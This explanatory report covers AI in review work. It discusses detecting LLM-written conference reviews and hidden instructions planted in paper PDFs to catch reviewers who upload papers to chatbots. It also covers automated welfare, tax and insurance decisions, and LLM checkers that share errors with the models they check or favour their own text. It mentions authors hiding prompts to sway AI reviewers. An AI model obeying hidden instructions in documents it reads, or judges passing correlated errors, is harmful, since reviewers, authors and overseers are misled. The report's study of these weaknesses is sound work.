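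The AAAI team is running a follow-up study at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology. The study uses a short anonymous questionnaire to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026). No results appear to be public yet.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

At AAAI, everyone knew which review came from a machine. ICLR's 2026 rules allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed the use and took responsibility for what they posted. In November 2025, after authors complained about reviews that read like chatbot output, the detection company Pangram ran its software on all the ICLR reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

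Pangram sells AI-detection software, so its error rate needs checking. The company says the software wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 texts written entirely by people. As a control, it tested reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The sample had more than 10,000 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, and the software classed none as fully AI-generated. Zero errors in 10,000 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the software would wrongly flag only about 23 of the 75,800 reviews from 2026.

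Reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished are a bigger problem for detectors. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram and four other detectors on old human reviews and on AI versions of them. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it classed 3.1% of the polished ones as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% figure may be too high.

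However, this kind of polishing can't account for much of it. If those rates held at ICLR, about 19% of the reviews would have to be fully generated for the software to flag 21%, even if all the others had been polished.

Some collaborations between reviewers and LLMs are harder to classify. LLMs asked to polish a review sometimes add content, especially if the reviewer also uploads the paper, and detectors then flag the result more often. A reviewer may also read the paper, note the main points and have an LLM write them up. When Saha and colleagues created reviews this way, the LLM expanded about 160 words of human points into about 680 words of text. A detector can correctly flag the prose of such a review as AI-generated even though the reviewer may have judged the paper.

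Emi argues that many reviewers let AI judge the papers for them, citing the higher average score of AI-generated reviews (about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones). But reviewers who rely on LLMs may also be more lenient or more rushed. ICLR had assigned each reviewer five papers to review in two weeks. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers would at least rule out differences between papers as the explanation.

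ICLR (2026) reports that it ran two detectors, rather than acting directly on Pangram's figure, and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs treated a flag as one sign of a poor review, alongside others such as excessive brevity. Reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews lose their place in the pool. This approach protects reviewers who used an LLM to improve the English of a careful review, but a competent AI-written review may also go unpenalized.

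ICLR was stricter about invented references in papers, where it could establish the facts. Software looked up every reference and flagged those it couldn't find, including some real ones whose titles the authors had translated. ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML, one of the three big machine-learning conferences, looked for evidence that wouldn't depend on writing style. For 2026, its Policy A banned LLMs from reviewing altogether, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they didn't mind.

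In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how they caught violations. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include both in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, both phrases would usually appear. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

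There are more than ten billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use the right one by chance. The organisers estimated the chance of any false flag among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. They also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

Four figures from this episode are easy to mix up:

- The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all those submitted.
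- A total of 506 reviewers, all under Policy A, wrote them.
- Of these, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", meaning authors who had agreed to review in return for having a paper considered.
- The conference rejected the 497 papers those 398 people had submitted on that basis. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper to lose.

The first version of the post wrongly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers corrected it in late March. They deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews.

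The 1% is a minimum, and it doesn't contradict Pangram's 21%. It is a percentage of a total that includes Policy B reviews, which nobody could flag. The trap also misses anyone who rewrote the LLM's answer or found the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap is easy to get around and that it was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

### Objections to the traps

A hidden phrase proves that an LLM processed the paper, but the reviewer may still have made the judgement. ICML's organisers acknowledge this and defend the penalties on the narrower ground that these reviewers broke a rule they had accepted. The reviewers' co-authors also had their papers rejected, though they may have known nothing about the reviews.

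argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post, attacks the whole exercise. It points out that ICML based its two policies on a survey that only 74 of 500 people answered, and that reviewers without a preference learned which policy applied to them from one of the conference's many long emails. Some may not have registered it. The post predicts that reviewers will soon strip out the hidden text before uploading a paper, and argues that a process handling more than 33,000 submissions was already meaningless. The NeurIPS experiments give that last complaint some support, but a process that does clearly better than chance isn't meaningless.

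NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026, to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the text in one paper because he converts papers into Word documents when he reviews them. He told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he assumed the authors were trying to manipulate an AI reviewer, so he rejected the paper. He reversed the decision only after finding similar text in a second paper. Some authors do try to manipulate AI reviewers this way, so his assumption was reasonable, and other reviewers may have made the same mistake without ever finding out. Auer also objects on principle that a trap "presumes bad faith".

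The NeurIPS committee replied that it can't discuss details without making the method less effective, and that it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper. That instruction doesn't help authors whose reviewer never asks. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

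ICML's very low false-flag rate may not carry over to NeurIPS. The phrases at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If the conference relies on stock phrases like this one, it will need other evidence before it accuses anyone.

### Rules at journals and funders

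Many journals and conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish a review but not to write one. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that Elsevier's updated policy lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they have written themselves, but forbids them to share the manuscript with an AI tool. Funders also worry about confidentiality. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them.

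The results from Saha and colleagues suggest that a journal can't use a detector to enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing. If 3% of polished reviews look AI-generated, a journal that received 10,000 polished reviews would accuse about 300 reviewers who had followed the rule. A complete ban is easier to enforce without false accusations, although reviewers who only polish will often go undetected. A journal can detect violations of a ban on uploading manuscripts by hiding an instruction to the AI in the manuscript.

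Publishers can also use AI to examine the reviews they already have. IOP Publishing, which belongs to the Institute of Physics, has built a tool that compares reviews with one another and piloted it on about 500,000 of them from 2020 to 2025, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review*. Having software vet the papers themselves is more ambitious, and such tools can also be easily deceived, according to Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026).

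PREreview, a site where anyone can publish reviews of preprints, expects people to write the reviews and declare any use of AI, and it says it doesn't want to be punitive. In *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, Sansing (2026) reports that some reviews look AI-written but carry no declaration. Sansing also reports that some reviewers declare their use of AI but publish several reviews in very quick succession, so readers can't tell whether they had time to read the papers.

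## Tax returns, benefit claims and insurance approvals

When a tax office, benefits agency or health insurer reviews a case, its decision determines whether someone receives money or care. A patient who is refused a treatment can't easily turn to another insurer, whereas a researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal. These institutions handle so many cases that much of their software ranks them instead of deciding them, and people investigate those near the top.

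### Rules, risk scores and file reading

A rule-based check compares a case with fixed conditions, such as whether the wages on a tax return match what the employer reported. Anyone who knows the rule can work out why a case failed. A risk score comes from a statistical model trained on past cases to identify features that tend to go with errors. The score is based on similar past cases, so a high score may justify opening the file but can't show that the claim is wrong. An LLM can read the file itself, for example a doctor's notes, and judge whether it contains what the insurer's conditions require.

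The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax office, uses both rules and scores to check returns. Its computers match returns against reports from employers and banks, and if the figures differ, the IRS can propose a change that the taxpayer may accept or dispute. It also scores returns by how much an audit would probably change the tax. Staff screen the high-scoring returns, choose some for audit and mark the items the auditor should look at. The taxpayer can appeal the auditor's conclusion.

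The IRS builds these scores partly from random audits, like those Boning and colleagues used to measure deterrence. Random audits are expensive and burden many honest taxpayers, but they reveal errors that the agency's existing scores would have missed.

A score can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Suppose one return has a 60% chance of overclaiming a $500 credit and another has a 20% chance of hiding $50,000 in tax. The first is more likely to contain an error, but its expected loss is $300, compared with $10,000 for the second. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of what to predict affects racial disparities in audits. The study estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, based on inferred race because the IRS doesn't record it. Much of the gap arose among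 people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. In simulations, selecting returns by total unpaid tax instead of by errors in such credits narrowed the gap.

### Robodebt was arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a simple automated calculation, not a learning system, though it often appears in lists of AI failures. Between 2015 and 2019 it compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient supplied no better evidence, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

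Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes steady earnings, which many people who need benefits don't have.

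Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and later agreed to refund or cancel about A$1.7 billion in debts affecting more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A more accurate AI model would not have helped, because the calculation officials had chosen was unlawful.

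### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for their risk of being wrong. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials had to search each file for a problem without being told why the application had scored highly.

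The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. But the score caused only part of the harm. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. The tax authority could also demand repayment of a full year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

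The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and was still processing claims for further losses. It is unclear how many of these parents the model had flagged. A fair model would have flagged fewer foreign parents, but a parent could still have lost a year's benefit over a missing signature.

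### What investigators never see

An agency that investigates only flagged cases learns how often its flags are right, but not how many errors it missed among the rest. This is known as selective feedback. Suppose software flags 500 of 10,000 benefit claims, and investigators check all 500 and find errors in 200. The agency then checks 400 of the other claims at random.

| | Claims | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
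|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| **Not flagged** | 9,500 | 400 | 20 | 475 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 900 | 220 | 675 |

The random checks put the error rate at about 6.8%, which means the flags catch only about 30% of errors. Before these checks, the agency knew of 200 wrong claims, or 2% of the total, and might have assumed that it had found nearly all of them. Because the sample was only 400 claims, the number of wrong claims among the unflagged could plausibly be from about 300 to 700, but even 300 is more than the software found.

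Selective feedback also distorts a model that learns from the agency's own investigations. If 5% of claims are wrong among citizens and non-citizens alike, but officials check 30% of the non-citizens' claims and 10% of the citizens', they will find about 15 wrong claims per 1,000 from non-citizens and 5 per 1,000 from citizens. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will learn that non-citizens' claims are three times as likely to be wrong. It will then flag more of them, and the next round of investigations will seem to confirm the difference.

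### Paying a vendor to refuse treatment

Health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, rarely required it, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) says the test aims to reduce fraud, waste and abuse. It covers treatments such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and steroid injections in the spine.

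In each state, a different technology company reviews the doctor's request and supporting records, then issues an approval or a "non-affirmation". A doctor who skips the request faces a review after treatment but before payment. CMS describes the companies' tools as AI and machine learning, which could mean anything from a risk score to an LLM reading the notes. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, says its technology automates approvals and never denies care.

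The vendors earn a share of the savings from refusals. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average regional cost of the refused treatment, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's accuracy and speed. The methodology document doesn't state the payment rate. According to a letter from the American Hospital Association quoted by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, CMS has indicated a rate of 10% to 20%. The hospitals object that this arrangement rewards vendors for denying appropriate care.

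CMS has tried to limit that incentive. A vendor isn't paid for a refusal that is overturned when a doctor resubmits the request or appeals, and it is paid at most once per patient for a given treatment. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, at the vendor's expense, and can ask each time to discuss the case with a clinician. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a vendor's pay or end its contract.

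These rules work best when somebody contests the refusal. Suppose a vendor earns $900 per refusal and wrongly refuses 100 requests. If doctors get 80 overturned, the vendor still collects $18,000 for the other 20, less the cost of handling the resubmissions. Only an audit that looks at uncontested refusals would find those 20. A formal appeal is also hard to reach. DLA Piper (2026) explains that it becomes available only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. A doctor who won't risk going unpaid can only keep resubmitting.

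### What WISeR has changed so far

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states in the WISeR prior authorization pilot with the rest of the country, before and after its launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other treatments covered fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services that did not yet need approval did not change significantly. WISeR therefore probably caused the drop.

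But we would expect a drop whether the reviewers were stopping waste or blocking care that patients needed, and Neprash said researchers can't yet tell from the study which is happening. Independent clinicians could reread a random sample of refusals and approvals to estimate how often each kind of decision is wrong. This check would still miss patients whose doctors never sent a request because they expected a refusal or didn't have time for the paperwork. Savings will also be hard to interpret because one product dominates the spending. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on these services in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

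There is better evidence of delays. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, told KFF Health News that he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned he needed approval only when he arrived for the first appointment (CBS News, *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). The head of Oklahoma's vendor called the rollout "aggressive". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and says the records describe slow responses and technical failures. Within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or a plan to correct problems.

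*AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, cites an estimate by federal and company officials that doctors in Texas got 62% of their requests approved on the first try. The other 38% shouldn't be read as an error rate, because some of those requests may have lacked a document and others may have been for the unnecessary treatments that WISeR is meant to stop.

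The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. Members of Congress have proposed bills to end the programme, but it was still running in November.

### What nH Predict does

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, under a program called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest such insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool, which is not an LLM, compares a patient leaving hospital with past patients and predicts, among other things, how long the person will stay in a nursing facility and how much function they will regain.

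Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off such care.

The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly working on continued stays, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who, according to the company, decide without relying on the tool. However, the same document says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's stay. The prediction could therefore affect when a case reaches a doctor, even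 if the doctor never sees the prediction. The size of this effect would depend on how free coordinators are to depart from the prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

*Senate report slams Medicare Advantage insurers for using predictive technology* (Vogel, 2024) reports that a Senate investigation found UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase doesn't show the effect of the nH Predict tool alone, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures when it took over the management of this care in July 2019.

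### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. The complaint bases this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, the appeals would show mistakes for only about 0.18% of patients. They therefore can't establish on their own whether the true error rate is below 1% or above 99%.

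The inspector general of the US health department has better data on a related question. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means:

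- 171 that the insurer reversed on appeal
- 9 that it upheld
- 820 that nobody appealed

So at least 17% of refusals were reversed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so fewer than 95% of the other 820 refusals would probably have been reversed on appeal. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or not know that they can. A reversal may be due to a document that the first reviewer didn't have. The inspector general reasonably concluded that some patients had initially been denied necessary care and that the unappealed refusals were a concern.

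For refusals by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. The figures cover admissions, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for those decisions in May 2023, so this isn't an error rate for the tool. The companies that used naviHealth may have a problem with their first reviews regardless of the technology. Refusal rates across the 19 insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Reviewers refused 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else.

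By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and win, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The company could use such a model to correct mistakes before patients have to complain, but it could equally use it to refuse claims from patients who are unlikely to appeal.

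### What the court will decide

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). They depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without showing that nH Predict was inaccurate, and showing that it was might not be enough to win.

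*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. It does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, so the plaintiffs' experts probably can't rerun it on old cases and measure its errors.

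UnitedHealth again denied the allegations in September 2026, and the court had not certified the case as a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set a trial-ready date of December 2027. That date may be pushed back, because on 1 September the judge asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

### Medicines and patents

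Drug regulators and patent offices review fewer cases, but each file can run to thousands of pages. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an LLM-based assistant called Elsa. The launch announcement lists uses such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and speeding up the review of trial plans, but gives no error rate. In December 2025 the FDA added optional agents for multi-step work, including reviews of products before they go on sale, and said people would oversee the agents. Under the European Medicines Agency's 2024 principles on LLMs, regulators' staff should check outputs and be careful about what information they enter.

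The US Patent and Trademark Office began testing an automated search in October 2025. Applicants who join the pilot pay a fee, and an AI tool searches for earlier inventions like theirs before an examiner takes up the case. They receive a ranked list of up to ten documents and don't have to respond, but they can narrow their claims or withdraw the application. The examiner still decides whether to grant the patent.

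## Shared errors when both producer and checker are models

A student, scientist or taxpayer can now use an LLM to produce work that an institution checks with another LLM. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker will approve many of the producer's errors. The value of the check depends on how often the checker fails on the items the producer got wrong, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

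### How an error survives a check

Suppose one model fills in a form and a second model answers the same questions separately. The institution accepts an answer if the two match, and asks a person if they differ. The chance that an item carries an undetected error is then:

P(producer wrong) × P(checker wrong, given that the producer is wrong) × P(both give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

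Suppose the producer and the checker each get 10% of questions wrong, each question has three possible wrong answers, and an error goes undetected when both models give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent and the wrong answers are equally likely, this happens on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.33% of questions. But if the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the producer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it happens on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of questions, nine times as many.

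| Per 1,000 items | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, accepted | 810 | 850 |
| Same wrong answer, accepted | about 3 | 30 |
| Answers differ, sent to a person | about 187 | 120 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The checker is 90% accurate in both columns. An institution that doesn't know the right answers would probably prefer the pair with shared errors, because those models agree more often and leave less work for people.

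Many checkers only approve or reject answers and don't produce their own to compare with the producer's. An error then goes undetected whenever the checker approves it. If the producer makes errors on 10% of items and the checker approves half of those errors, 5% of items carry an undetected error.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 LLMs and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. They would have matched a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 LLMs and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

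Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so people who answer wrongly would also match more than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. For example, if one option is the answer you get by forgetting to convert the units, everyone who forgets will choose it. The 60% match rate therefore doesn't show that LLMs are more alike than people.

On Helm, the mistakes of two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often, but the rate rose by more than 5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. The accuracy result is more worrying for anyone choosing a checker, because a better checker makes fewer mistakes, but those it still makes are more likely to match a good producer's. In a third dataset, 20 LLMs rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, deviations from human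 ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues also had the best model from each company mark the others on Helm, using its own answers as the answer key. They overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models because they couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question they had got wrong. A student who knows more than the checker could lose marks in the same way.

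Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. It is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

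To get the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and add up the products. The measure uses the average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option. For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always put all their probability on one option, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 means they are identical.

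Goel and colleagues had nine LLMs mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate checkers, but the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

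### Whether newer models differ more

These were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, but tests on 2026 models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three models, each from a different company, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent checkers would. Five small models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

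Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because checkers that answer correctly are marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong, and each checker makes independent mistakes on 5% of questions. The checkers will then appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing official answers made little difference to their results, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong official answers hardly matter.

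Institutions often use models to apply marking guides. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on nine sets of work, including learners' essays and chemistry answers. It used three inexpensive 2026 LLMs and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven sets that used graded levels, the models agreed with each other more than with the human markers. The LLMs in the OpRaise study of university essays did the same. On Jev's 84 most confident errors across these seven sets, the LLMs gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

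This suggests that a checker with a different design won't necessarily make different mistakes. But the human markers disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that several people had marked, so it isn't clear that Jev was always wrong. On the learners' essays, the LLMs repeated Jev's errors only about 9 percentage points more often than expected, and most of the repeats occurred because all the machines marked more harshly than people.

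Researchers haven't established why the errors are shared. LLMs are trained on much of the same text, and some are also trained on the output of other LLMs. The training code for Perplexity's Decider, another model in this study, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the training examples.

### How much a panel adds

An institution might hope to solve the problem by using several models and taking a vote. If M checkers have error rates with the same variance and any two have an error correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of a smaller number of independent checkers:

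effective size = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Averaging the scores of M independent checkers divides the variance by M. If their errors have correlation ρ, the resulting variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ, because each checker partly repeats the others' errors. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 therefore reduce the variance only as much as 3/2.2, or about 1.36, independent reviewers would.

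| Correlation | 3 checkers | 5 checkers | 9 checkers | Unlimited checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, a thousand checkers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The three new models that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to 1.41 independent checkers. Their majority vote was right on 93% of the pairs, compared with an average of 92% for a single model. On 300 other pairs, which concerned safety, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average model 71%. A majority vote can do worse than the average model when two models make the same mistake and outvote the third.

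*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It counted the answer most often chosen by 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and the best single model did as well as the whole panel. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items on which they all agreed.

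The easy ways to make a panel more varied didn't help. Rewording the instructions and adding randomness to the models' answers left the panel's effective size almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Using models from different companies isn't enough either, since each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different families.

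Mixing strong and weak models adds variety. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. On the first set of pairs, however, the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93% for the three new models alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel did better than those three models, at 71%. Weak checkers make different mistakes partly because they make so many, so an institution should test a panel's accuracy as well as its effective size.

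The average correlation can also hide a voting bloc. Suppose three of five checkers always make the same mistakes and the other two are independent. Only three of the ten pairs are correlated, so the average correlation is 0.3 and the formula gives an effective size of 2.3. But the three identical votes always form a majority, so the panel is no better than one checker.

### Do LLMs prefer their own text?

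If a student writes an essay with the same LLM that marks it, the model may favour its own writing, which is called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a good model that ranks its own answers highly may be ranking them correctly.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different models' rankings of the same answer. Eight LLMs answered 620 questions from American doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight showed the effect, including the two whose answers ranked last overall. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7.

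Hiding the authors' names did not prevent the preference in this test, and it fell slightly when the researchers revealed the names. The models are therefore probably responding to style, format or content that resembles what they would write themselves.

Other studies find much less self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions to which a model had given a wrong or inferior answer and measured how often it preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the model's answer with an equally bad one from another model, and the judging model often still chose the bad answer. Subtracting this effect left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons, though some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers. The study tested older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

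*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports tests of ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant self-preference overall after allowing for quality, although the models varied a lot. It used scores, whereas Ansari and colleagues relied mainly on rankings, which may explain part of the difference in their results. When Ansari and colleagues looked at scores instead, only four of their eight models clearly favoured their own answers, and two scored their own answers lower than the other models did.

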